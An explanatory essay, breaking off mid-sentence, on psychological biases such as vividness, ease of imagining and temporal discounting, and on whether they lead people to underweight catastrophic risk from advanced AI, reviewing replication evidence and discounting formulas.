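# Psychological biases that make distant, hard-to-visualise risks seem less pressing, and how they apply to advanced AI

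## What the four mechanisms are and how to test whether they matter

Some writers on catastrophe use psychological research on predictable errors of judgement to explain why dangers that are distant or hard to picture get less attention than their probability and size justify. Four mechanisms matter for their argument: people give vivid information more weight than abstract evidence, discount losses that come late, overestimate the importance of whatever they are paying attention to, and believe that the world is broadly just. Advanced AI seems a natural case for all four, since its worst outcomes have never happened and most descriptions of them are abstract.

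Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has described something like this in himself. He read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which Stuart Russell warns that humanity could lose control of machines more capable than itself. As Bengio recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he understood the argument "intellectually" but had not digested what it meant for his own career. He was glad that other people studied AI safety, and kept trying to build deliberate reasoning into neural networks. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his "visceral" reaction after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, followed by months of adjustment. In 2023 he signed a public letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

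### The four mechanisms

The *vividness effect* is the claimed tendency of concrete, emotional or easily pictured information to influence people more than abstract information that is equally good or better evidence. On this account, Russell's abstract argument influenced Bengio less than the systems in his own laboratory, which were so incompetent beside humans that he found it "difficult to feel a threat". The related *availability heuristic* is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A dull event from last week can be easy to recall without being vivid, so experiments that support one effect do not necessarily support the other.

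*Temporal discounting* means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. Someone who discounts by 3 per cent a year treats a loss of 100 in thirty years like a loss of about 41 today. Bengio thought that worries about human survival would matter only in a distant future, so discounting would have given them less weight. Doubt about whether a loss will happen also reduces its weight, but separately, by lowering its estimated probability.

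The *focusing illusion* is the tendency to overrate the importance of whatever one is thinking about. Bengio was focused on the good that AI could do in medicine and climate work, and on an absorbing research problem. If the illusion affected him, these seemed important partly because he was thinking about them.

*Just-world belief*, the belief that people generally get what they deserve, fits the case least well. Someone who held it might expect that useful work done in good faith would not ruin people who had done nothing to deserve it. But Bengio describes the wish to see oneself as good, which people can have whether or not they believe the world is fair.

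Bengio's earlier belief about timing may also explain his delay. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so he could have accepted Russell's argument and still reasonably left it for later. After ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4, he revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and changed his behaviour accordingly. Because ChatGPT was both a vivid experience and strong evidence about timing, we can't tell from his story whether a bias was involved or he simply changed his mind in response to evidence. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying vividness while holding the evidence fixed.

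### A standard of correct judgement

People *underweight* a risk when they give it less weight, in judgement or in action, than its probability and size warrant by a stated standard. The standard is needed because calling someone biased without one only expresses disagreement.

Standards come in at least two kinds. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, use a definition in which a cognitive bias systematically distorts people's picture of objective reality. Applying this definition requires knowing the facts. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes a study where the facts were known. People judged that accidents kill as many people as disease does, but disease kills about sixteen times as many, which can be checked against mortality records.

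*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, instead defines a cognitive bias as a systematic deviation from norms of rationality. By this definition, we can sometimes identify a bias without knowing the facts, because the judgement breaks a rule of reasoning. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a description of a woman called Linda that suggested she was a feminist. About 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller at all. This error, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, is a mistake whatever the facts about Linda, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

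There is no known rate of AI catastrophes against which to check people's estimates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rightly points out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. But being hard to imagine isn't evidence that a threat is probable, either. The easiest way to show that people underweight AI risk is therefore to find inconsistencies, as when someone puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent but prepares as if it were zero.

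Even then, people can disagree about what consistency demands. Bengio retells a 1939 exchange between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Two people who both accept Fermi's estimate could still disagree in this way if they are guarding against different errors, as when a scientist is trying not to overclaim and an official is trying not to be caught unprepared.

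Yudkowsky himself advises showing that an opponent has the facts wrong before diagnosing the psychology. This rule is hard to follow for AI because people dispute the facts, but without it almost any opinion can be attributed to bias.

*Transformative AI* here means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term follows Karnofsky (2016), who in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This bar is high enough that *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes different levels of transformation, places even AI surveillance that could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments well below it. The definition covers both good and bad changes. A person may expect transformative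 AI next year and not fear it, so a low level of worry is not enough to show that they are neglecting a risk.

### Three questions for each mechanism

**Is the effect real, and how large is it?** Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (SD), dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Suppose people rate their worry about a danger from 0 to 100, and individual ratings typically spread about 20 points around the average. If a group that reads a story averages 52 and a group that reads statistics averages 50, the effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1 SD, which is real but too small to notice by talking to the participants.

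Suppose a hundred laboratories ran that experiment with 50 people in each group. Groups this small typically differ by about 0.2 SD by chance alone, so a result would have to reach roughly 0.4 SD to be statistically significant. About seven laboratories would get a significant result in the expected direction. *Publication bias* is the tendency for such results to be published while the others are not. If journals published only those seven, readers would find an average effect of nearly half an SD, about five times the true effect, and seven independent teams apparently in agreement. *Replication*, which means repeating the study, usually with more participants, can correct this. With 2,000 people in each group, the repeat would find an effect close to the true 0.1 SD.

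The invented numbers are close to real replication results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Nature, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018. For 151 of the findings (55 per cent), the replication gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which for two equal groups means the difference shrank from about half an SD to a fifth. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because the researchers repeated only positive results, and luck had helped some of those. Still, a reasonable starting estimate for a single small experiment on vividness or just-world belief is roughly even odds that it replicates, with a smaller effect if it does.

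**Does the effect extend from small laboratory stakes to future catastrophes?** A student who misranks two sentences about Linda loses nothing. Roy-Stang and Davies report that when later experimenters repeated the Linda study, 58 per cent of participants made the error. The rate fell to 33 per cent with a mild incentive, and to about 17 per cent when people could consult two others. These are large reductions, though they are compatible with Yudkowsky's point that payment generally fails to *eliminate* biases. Governments and AI companies decide in groups, with a great deal at stake, so error rates from solitary volunteers may overstate theirs.

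However, people who misjudge ordinary risks can learn from their losses, which is impossible after an extinction. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of extinction risks. In 2025, Roy-Stang and Davies were still proposing experiments to test whether the biases they had listed affect judgements about AI.

**Does the effect lead people to neglect AI risk?** A mechanism can be real, large and relevant to AI and still make people more worried rather than less. Roy-Stang and Davies point out that a person who has just watched a film about killer robots may judge AI more dangerous, while a film that portrays AI favourably may make it seem safer. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments that speakers give about AI risk. Six speakers held that complacency delays safety work, in part because people do not viscerally grasp the danger. Two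 held that a century of robot-takeover fiction has conditioned the public to fear AI. Both groups could be right about different people, or about the same people at different times.

### Earlier lists of biases

Several authors have applied the psychology of bias to AI or to human extinction, but their lists overlap only partly with the four mechanisms. Yudkowsky's chapter is the oldest of three prominent ones. He covers availability, and suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never been through one. The chapter has no section on discounting, the focusing illusion or just-world belief. It addresses vividness through the conjunction fallacy, since a detailed story about how humanity will avoid a disaster can create false confidence as easily as a detailed story of disaster can create alarm. Yudkowsky also mentions people who respond to talk of extinction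 by saying that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. This sounds a little like just-world belief, but he offers it as a personal observation and ties it to the way people treat the end of the world as myth.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a shorter list in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival, and published it years later. Many bias experiments had failed to replicate by then, so Critch chose biases that had held up well and seemed clearly relevant: the illusion of control, insensitivity to the scale of a harm, escalating commitment to a failing project, growing fondness for whatever is familiar, and optimism about one's own risks. None of the four mechanisms is on the list, but this is only weak evidence against them, because Critch was asking how developers might misjudge a dangerous system they had built, not why other people might neglect a distant risk.

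Roy-Stang and Davies discuss twenty biases, chosen for their apparent relevance to AI safety, and dropped candidates for which they found the evidence less convincing. The list includes availability, under which they discuss emotional and memorable headlines, but again omits discounting, the focusing illusion and just-world belief. They also cite a finding that people are more prone to ignore the scale of a harm when a decision is close to them in time and in feeling, which complicates the idea that distance dulls judgement. They infer that officials may weigh large differences in harm more accurately while the crisis still seems far away.

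## Experiments on vivid stories, statistics and ease of imagining

The headlines and films that Roy-Stang and Davies discuss could affect how people judge catastrophes in several ways. A vivid story may outweigh statistics that a person has just read, leave a memory that comes to mind easily when the person later judges a risk, or help the person picture an event that has never happened. Psychologists have tested these effects separately, and the evidence is fairly good for ease of recall and mixed for vivid stories outweighing statistics. It is thinnest for the claim that matters most for AI, that people judge an event less likely when they have trouble imagining it.

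### Stories against statistics

In 1977 the psychologists Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett published an experiment on how psychology students choose courses. Some students read the average ratings that earlier students had given each course. Others heard a few students rate the courses in person and add brief comments. The comments influenced course choices much more than the averages did, although the averages summed up the opinions of far more people.

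Nisbett and Lee Ross later proposed an explanation, summarised in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (Smith and Shaffer, 2000). Vivid information attracts attention, so people think about it more and go over it repeatedly. They then remember it more easily when they make a judgement, and give it more weight than dull information of the same quality.

There is good evidence that stories come to mind more easily than statistics. In experiments reported in *Stories, statistics, and memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2023), the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs shrank by 73 per cent within a day, while the effect of a story shrank by only 32 per cent. If a story and a statistic were equally persuasive at first, the story would therefore have about two and a half times as much influence a day later.

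The course experiment is weaker evidence for an effect of vividness than it looks, because the live comments differed from the averages in several ways. A student who hears that the lectures are dull but the reading is excellent learns something that an average rating leaves out. A student who doesn't know how to interpret an average would also ignore it however vivid the comments were. To isolate vividness, an experimenter has to give everyone the same arguments and change only how concrete or colourful they are.

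When researchers did this, the effect often disappeared. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). One possible explanation is that participants in a laboratory know they are supposed to pay attention. A vivid message has no advantage over a dull one if people read both carefully, but it may have one in ordinary life, where messages compete for attention.

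Frey and Eagly tested this excuse in 1993 by letting some participants attend to whatever they liked while a recorded message played. To their surprise, the vivid message was less persuasive than the dull one under these conditions, and a second experiment gave the same result. One of their messages argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, and its vivid version called the terrorists "these foaming martyrs". Smith and Shaffer sensibly suggest that someone who pictures a foaming martyr on their flight probably wants to hear about the threat, so the image works against the argument.

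Smith and Shaffer then ran their own experiment, in which 45 students read one of three versions of some health advice. The plain version said that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. A second version mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and a third said that reactions slow "to a snail's pace". Students who read about the bloody accidents later recalled an average of 6.5 arguments, while those who read the snail version or the plain version recalled 4.2. A vivid image therefore seems to help people remember a message only when it illustrates the point rather than just decorating the text. This was a small experiment on memory, though, and people can remember an argument without being convinced by it.

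Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments (7,575 participants) that compared a vivid message with a dull one. On average, vividness moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations, and intentions to act by 0.39, in the direction the message recommended. They found no sign that images persuaded people more when they fitted the argument.

Even these modest averages are probably too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed outlying results, the effects nearly halved, to 0.17 and 0.22 SD. They describe their findings as unchanged because the effects stayed above zero. They also left out non-significant results whenever the original paper gave no averages, which removes failures more often than successes. Finally, they concluded that publication bias was unlikely because a test of whether small studies reported larger effects narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09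 for intentions). With only a few dozen studies, a near miss is poor evidence that such bias was unlikely.

Their results are even less encouraging for anyone who wants to use vivid messages as warnings. Most of the experiments concerned advertisements or health advice. Vividness had an effect on attitudes about 0.4 SD larger when the topic was pleasant, such as a product, than when it was unpleasant, such as a disease. Personal testimony appeared to influence intentions more than other kinds of vividness, but that comparison depends on five experiments, including one with a reported effect of 2.2 SD, which is far larger than almost any other in persuasion research.

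Vivid messages may work better on pleasant topics because of the thoughts they prompt. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, proposed that vividness works by bringing more thoughts to mind, so its effect depends on whether those thoughts favour the message. Blondé and Girandola found some support for this. Vivid messages changed attitudes more in experiments where participants reported more positive thoughts, although only six experiments had measured them. On this account, a vivid description of an AI takeover could worry one reader and remind another of a silly film.

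People may also overrate how persuasive vividness is. Collins and colleagues found in 1988 that participants judged vivid messages to be more persuasive, but did not change their own attitudes any more after reading them than after reading less vivid ones. This would explain why people still believe that vividness persuades, despite so many experiments that gave the idea little support. It is also a reason to be cautious about claims that the public ignores AI risk because nobody has described it vividly enough.

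Experiments that compare anecdotes directly with statistics, as Borgida and Nisbett did, have had clearer results. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that their relative persuasiveness depends on how emotionally involved people are. Anecdotes are more persuasive when the threat is severe, concerns health or affects the reader personally, while statistics are more persuasive when it is mild, does not concern health or affects other people. Anxiety may be part of the reason. *How anxiety leads to suboptimal decisions under risky choice situations* (Yang, Saini and Freling, 2015) links it to relying on anecdotes even when better statistics are available.

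AI catastrophe falls on both sides of this division. It is about as severe as a threat can be, but many people regard it as a technical matter that will affect somebody else, if it affects anyone. Freling and colleagues' result suggests that these uninvolved people, who are supposedly the ones neglecting the risk, would respond better to statistics than to stories. If so, a shortage of gripping stories is not a good explanation for their lack of concern. The comparison has limits, because statistics about AI catastrophe are forecasts rather than counts of past events, and readers may reasonably trust them less.

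### Identified victims

A well-known variant of the vividness claim is the *identified-victim effect*, the tendency to give more help to one named person than to a large number of anonymous people. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars for filling in a questionnaire and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa gave $1.17. In another of their experiments, people gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone, $1.14 after reading only the statistics and $1.43 after reading both, possibly because the figures dampened their sympathy.

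Small and her colleagues explained this by saying that a single face arouses sympathy, which prompts people to give, while statistics arouse little. In their account, statistics also encourage people to calculate, which weakens whatever sympathy they already had.

A larger study casts doubt on the effect itself. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reported repeating two of the original experiments with about 1,000 online participants. Donations were essentially the same whether people were shown an identified victim or statistics. These donations were hypothetical, whereas participants in 2007 gave away real money, so the results aren't perfectly comparable. But earlier research also suggests that any effect is small. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 tests in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. Maier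 and colleagues reanalysed those tests and found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller.

The identifiable victim effect, at 0.1 SD or less, could explain very little of the public's indifference to a future AI catastrophe, whose victims have no names or faces yet. The experiments also measured generosity towards people who were already in trouble, not judgements about whether a disaster was coming.

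### Ease of recall

The availability heuristic doesn't require a story or any emotion. It usually works well, because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to think of.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested whether people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, using the letters K, L, N, R and V. All five appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first, but it is much easier to recall words by their first letter. Of 152 participants, 105 thought that most of the five letters were more common in first place. The typical participant estimated that first place was twice as common. In other versions of the experiment, paying people for accuracy had no effect.

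However, Tversky and Kahneman chose their five letters from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first, so the letters were not a fair sample. A participant could have got all five wrong by assuming that consonants come first more often than third, which is true of most consonants. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in 1998, people's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies and did not show the bias that availability predicts.

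Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments holds up better. Participants listened to 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. One list had famous women such as Elizabeth Taylor alongside less famous men. Of the 99 people asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. A separate group tried to write the names down and remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others.

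This leaves open how people made their judgement. They may have noticed that the famous names came to mind easily, or they may have recalled as many names as they could and roughly counted them, which is a reasonable way to estimate a quantity from memory. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two explanations by asking some people for six examples of their own assertive behaviour and others for twelve. The people who produced twelve had more evidence that they were assertive, but they found the task harder and rated themselves as less assertive than the people who produced six. Apparently they took the difficulty as a sign that they couldn't be very assertive.

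Fox (2006), in *The availability heuristic in the classroom*, found the same paradox among 64 business students evaluating a negotiation course. Those who had to list ten possible improvements then rated the course more highly than those who had to list two, probably because the difficulty of thinking of ten criticisms made the course seem quite good.

Many researchers have used this design since. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found an average correlation of 0.25, or about half a standard deviation, in those that followed the standard design. Their corrections for publication bias reduced this to between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was smaller in the largest studies, and the correlation fell to 0.14 when the analysis gave them more weight. So the effect is probably real but smaller than most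 published experiments suggest.

Weingarten and Hutchinson also estimated how much of the effect was due to the feeling of ease, using studies that had asked people how easy it was to find examples. The feeling accounted for between a third and a half of the effect. One suggested explanation for the rest is that people who struggle to find a twelfth example start thinking of counterexamples instead. The effect may also depend on how much people care about the topic. In two early experiments, people with a personal stake in the topic relied on the number of examples they had produced, while people without a stake relied on how easy it was to produce them.

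In all these experiments, participants were asked about things they could remember at least a few examples of. Nobody can remember an AI system destroying a civilisation, so none of the experiments matches that case. The closest finding is that people lower their estimates when examples feel hard to recall. Whether being unable to recall any example has a stronger effect, or leads people to give up on memory and reason in some other way, is a question for experiments on imagination.

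### Ease of imagining

Tversky and Kahneman suggested at the end of their 1973 paper that people judge an event differently when it seems so unusual that nothing in the past is relevant. They try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems likely if a plausible story comes to mind, and impossible or very unlikely if none does. Since it is hard to keep track of several changes at once, people mostly construct simple stories in which nearly everything stays the same. Someone who tries to imagine advanced AI this way might picture the present world with a better chatbot and see nothing to fear.

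A year later, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the example of a dangerous expedition, whose risks people judge by imagining difficulties that the team could not cope with. They suggested that an expedition may look terrifying because its disasters are easy to picture, and that people may greatly underestimate a risk because its dangers are hard to conceive of. Neither paper tested these suggestions in an experiment.

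Experimenters soon confirmed that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the American presidential election, shortly before the 1976 vote. Students who had imagined a candidate winning were more inclined to predict that he would, though they had received no new information about either man.

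But both of these outcomes were easy to imagine. For AI, the question is what happens when people try to picture a danger and can't do it well. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, reprint a 1985 experiment that tested this. They told students that Hyposcenia-B, a disease they had invented, was spreading on their campus. Some students were told that its symptoms were low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, which most people have had and can easily picture. Others were told that the symptoms were a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also had to imagine having the disease and describe what it would be like.

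Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Those who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read about those. Sherman and colleagues explained both results by suggesting that people notice how hard an event is to picture and use that difficulty to judge how likely it is.

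This experiment is the closest match to a risk like AI takeover in the laboratory evidence on these effects, because the danger was new, the participants had never met a case of it, and for half of them it was hard to picture. The result also suggests that telling people to imagine a catastrophe can backfire. Petrova and Cialdini (2005), in *Fluency of Consumption Imagery and the Backfire Effects of Imagery Appeals*, found a similar effect in advertising, where inviting people to imagine using a product can make it less attractive if the product is hard to picture.

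One experiment with students is still limited evidence, especially since findings of this kind often fail to replicate. The result may also have another explanation, because most of the students had already had the symptoms that were easy to imagine. A student who often gets headaches might sensibly think she is prone to a disease that causes them, and one with a healthy liver might think she is less prone to a disease that affects it. Separating imagination from experience would require symptoms that are equally unfamiliar but differ in how easy they are to picture. The students were also judging their own chance of catching a disease within an ordinary human life. Later research has made distant or invisible risks more personal. *Risks, real and imagined* (Bulley and Schacter, 2021) describes a study in which older adults saw a greater risk from Covid after imagining how they might catch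 it, but this is also a risk to one's own health.

If people judge a new danger by how easily they can picture it, their estimates should depend on the experiences they can draw on. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues investigated this in 2020 by asking 4,525 Americans how deadly Covid was. Their paper, *Imagining the Future* (2023), mentions the arrival of AI as an example of a novel shock. On average, respondents estimated that 8.6 per cent of infected people would die, and the median estimate was 3.3 per cent. The scientific estimate at the time was about 0.7 per cent. People who had recently been in hospital for a reason other than Covid gave higher estimates for the general population than people who had not (11.8 per cent against 7.9), although their stays gave them no information about how deadly the virus was.

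People aged 18 to 30 put their chance of dying if infected with Covid at 8 per cent on average, when it was around 0.01 per cent. People over 69 put theirs at 3.6 per cent, when it was about 4.7 per cent. Bordalo and colleagues think that older people have more memories of every kind, including memories of illnesses they survived, and that these make it harder for them to imagine dying of Covid. Surveys can't establish this, since young and old people differ in many other respects. So the researchers also ran an experiment about the risk of a serious cyberattack, and prompted randomly chosen participants to recall particular experiences. Recalling an experience that resembled a cyberattack raised people's estimates of the risk more than recalling one that did not, even when the similar experience had nothing to do with computers.

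Two people who know equally little about a new danger can therefore be wrong in opposite directions. Most of the Covid respondents overestimated the risk even though the disease was new, probably because everyone knows what a severe illness is like. An AI takeover resembles fewer things in ordinary life, which may make it hard to imagine, or people may rely on images from science fiction.

Adding detail can make a strange event easier to picture, and it too can distort judgement. Yudkowsky describes a test that Tversky and Kahneman carried out at a conference of professional forecasters in the early 1980s. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, committing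 the same fallacy as in the Linda experiment. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the forecasters had a story to follow.

Details that come with numbers can have the opposite effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found across thirteen experiments that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each path to it. Each path is less likely than the outcome itself, and the small numbers seem to lower people's estimates. A forecaster who gives five routes to an AI disaster, each with a 1 or 2 per cent chance, may leave readers less worried than one who tells a single good story, even if the five routes together are much more likely than the story.

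### Rare events from experience and from description

People also learn about risks from experience, which predictably leads them to underestimate rare ones. Suppose a town has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flood each year. The chance of twenty years in a row without one is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. A resident who sees no serious flood in that time and judges by experience alone will conclude that the risk is zero.

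The remaining 18 per cent overestimate the risk. Most of them see exactly one flood, and one flood in twenty years suggests an annual risk of 5 per cent, five times the true figure. The average estimate across many such towns is correct. But more than four people in five underestimate the risk, so if the towns vote on flood defences, the majority will be wrong. These errors don't require a bias in how people think. People accurately report what happened, and their only mistake is to treat twenty years as a large enough sample.

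In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared choices based on descriptions of gambles with choices based on experience. In one problem, participants chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. Some participants read this description. Others learned about the options by pressing buttons that drew sample outcomes from each, as many times as they liked, before making one choice that counted. Of those who read the description, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who sampled.

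As in the flood example, the main reason is that people often see too few outcomes to encounter the rare one. A typical participant drew about fifteen outcomes, seven or eight from each option. With seven draws, the chance of never seeing a loss that happens one time in ten is 48 per cent. Dirk Wulff and colleagues reviewed more than 70,000 such choices in 2018 and confirmed that small samples explain most of the difference between the groups. Some difference remained even when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability predicts, so they may also give it less weight when they decide. This evidence is much more extensive and consistent than the evidence on vivid messages.

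People who read about a rare event tend instead to give it too much weight. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman used choices between described gambles to estimate how much weight people give to different probabilities. By their formula, a 1 per cent chance of a loss influences a typical person's choice about as much as a 4 per cent chance should. This is partly why people buy insurance and lottery tickets.

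Elke Weber, one of Hertwig's co-authors, applied the distinction to climate change in 2006. Scientists know about climate change from data and models, but most people know the climate from the weather they have lived through, which changes slowly and is rarely disastrous. Weber argued that when personal experience conflicts with a statistical description, people usually rely on their experience, because it arouses feelings such as fear and the description mostly does not. People therefore worry too little about a rare disaster until it happens, and can worry too much for a while afterwards.

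For an AI catastrophe, everyone alive is in the position of the 82 per cent, because their experience so far has been reassuring. For extinction it always would be, since no one would survive to learn otherwise. But people also read descriptions and estimates of the risk, and in the gambling experiments, reading about rare losses led people to give them too much weight. Whether people underestimate the risk or overreact to it presumably depends on which source they rely on. Someone who accepts a published estimate of 5 per cent and thinks about it like a described gamble may well overreact. Someone who relies on years of using software that sometimes failed but never did serious harm will probably expect more of the same. The gambling experiments don't show which kind of person is more common, since each participant learned in only one way and had no reason to doubt the numbers.

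## Models and experiments on how delay reduces the weight of a loss

Someone can accept a published estimate of the risk from AI, picture the danger clearly and still do nothing because it seems a long way off. The gambling experiments involved no delay, so they can't show how much this matters. Economists and psychologists have studied delay separately, mostly by asking people to choose between sums of money at different dates. They have found that most people give later outcomes less weight, which may be reasonable. Some people also seem to discount later outcomes in a way that would make them abandon their own plans, which looks more like a mistake.

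### Three formulas

Suppose a government can pay £40 billion on a certain date to avert a loss of £100 billion ten years later. The plan looks worth it if the loss, reduced for delay, is still larger than the cost. Economists and psychologists mostly use one of three formulas to calculate this reduction.

*Exponential discounting* takes off the same percentage for every year of delay:

V = A / (1 + r)^D

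Here V is the weight the outcome gets now, A is its size when it arrives, D is the delay in years, and r is the annual discount rate. With r at 3 per cent, the loss of 100 counts as 74.4 on the payment date, so paying 40 looks worthwhile. It looked worthwhile twenty years earlier too, because both figures were smaller but the ratio of loss to cost was 1.86, as it is at every date.

An exponential discounter can still neglect the future. At any discount rate above about 9.6 per cent, the loss counts for less than the cost, and the government refuses to pay. But it would have refused twenty years earlier too, so its preference hasn't changed.

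*Hyperbolic discounting* is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The parameter k acts as the discount rate, and a larger k means more discounting. With k at 0.25 a year, the first year of delay removes 20 per cent of an outcome's weight, while the thirtieth removes only about 3 per cent of what is left. Twenty years before the payment date, the cost counts as 6.7 and the loss as 11.8, so the government approves the plan. When the payment falls due, the cost counts as the full 40 and the loss as only 28.6, so the government cancels the plan. Both figures grew as the dates approached, but the cost grew faster because it was nearer. The government changes its mind about two years and eight months before the payment date, even without new information.

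The *beta-delta model* treats the present as special and discounts everything after it exponentially. An outcome that happens now keeps its full weight, and a later one gets

V = β × δ^D × A

where δ (delta) is the fraction of weight that survives each year of delay, and β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1 that applies once to anything that isn't immediate. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1/1.03, which matches a 3 per cent discount rate, the government intends to pay until the last moment. A year before the payment date, the cost counts as 19.4 and the loss as 36.1. On the day itself, the cost is immediate and escapes the halving, and the government cancels.

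| Formula | 20 years before the payment date | On the payment date |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, r = 3% | cost 22.1, loss 41.2: pay | cost 40, loss 74.4: pay |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | cost 6.7, loss 11.8: pay | cost 40, loss 28.6: cancel |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.5, δ = 1/1.03 | cost 11.1, loss 20.6: pay | cost 40, loss 37.2: cancel |

The hyperbolic and beta-delta models therefore predict that people will sincerely support precautions that start in several years, then oppose them when it is time to make the sacrifices they require. A survey that asked only about future precautions would overstate these people's prudence.

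*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the exponential formula to a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Samuelson did not base the formula on observations of how people choose, and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that they behave as it requires. Other economists adopted it largely because it was simple and resembled the familiar formula for compound interest.

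Earlier economists had explained impatience in several ways. In 1834 John Rae pointed to the uncertainty of life, and observed that sailors and soldiers spend freely. In 1889 Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk suggested that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants, especially remote ones, because they lack the imagination or don't make the effort. If he was right, discounting comes partly from the same difficulty in imagining things that Sherman and colleagues studied with their invented disease. A writer who lists "hard to picture" and "far away" as separate reasons why people neglect AI risk may then be counting some of the same error twice.

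### Money won and money lost

Frederick and colleagues found that almost every assumption behind the exponential model fails in at least some situations. They found "spectacular variation" in researchers' estimates of discount rates, from minus 6 per cent a year to infinity. Some of the variation comes from differences in method, but they argue that it also arises because people don't have a single discount rate. People have many reasons for caring less about a later outcome, and those reasons apply to some choices more than others.

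More recent figures for the discount rate also differ widely. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the mean rate in experiments was about 33 per cent a year, while models of whole economies typically use about 5 per cent. A loss ten years away keeps about 6 per cent of its weight at the higher rate and 61 per cent at the lower. Knowing that people discount the future therefore explains very little about their attitude to AI unless we also know the rate.

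Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, analysed the choices of 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants first chose between receiving about a tenth of an average household's monthly income immediately and receiving 10 per cent more in a year. For Americans, the choice was $500 now or $550 in twelve months. Those who took the immediate money were then offered $600 for waiting, and finally $750. Other questions asked about making payments instead of receiving money. All the choices were hypothetical, though Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that people choose similarly when the money is real.

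An international study found discounting in every country, and it varied much more among people within a country than between countries. Discounting was steeper where inflation was extreme, which is reasonable because money promised for next year will buy much less there.

The study also looked for five patterns that the exponential model can't explain, and 54 per cent of participants showed at least one. *Present bias* is the closest match to the cancelled plan in the worked example, but most participants did not show it. Someone with present bias prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one. The most common pattern by a wide margin was for delay to reduce the weight of a gain more than that of a loss, which 40 per cent of participants showed and which ranked first in 49 of the 61 countries. Someone with this pattern would rather receive $500 now than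 $550 in a year, but would also rather *pay* $500 now than $550 in a year.

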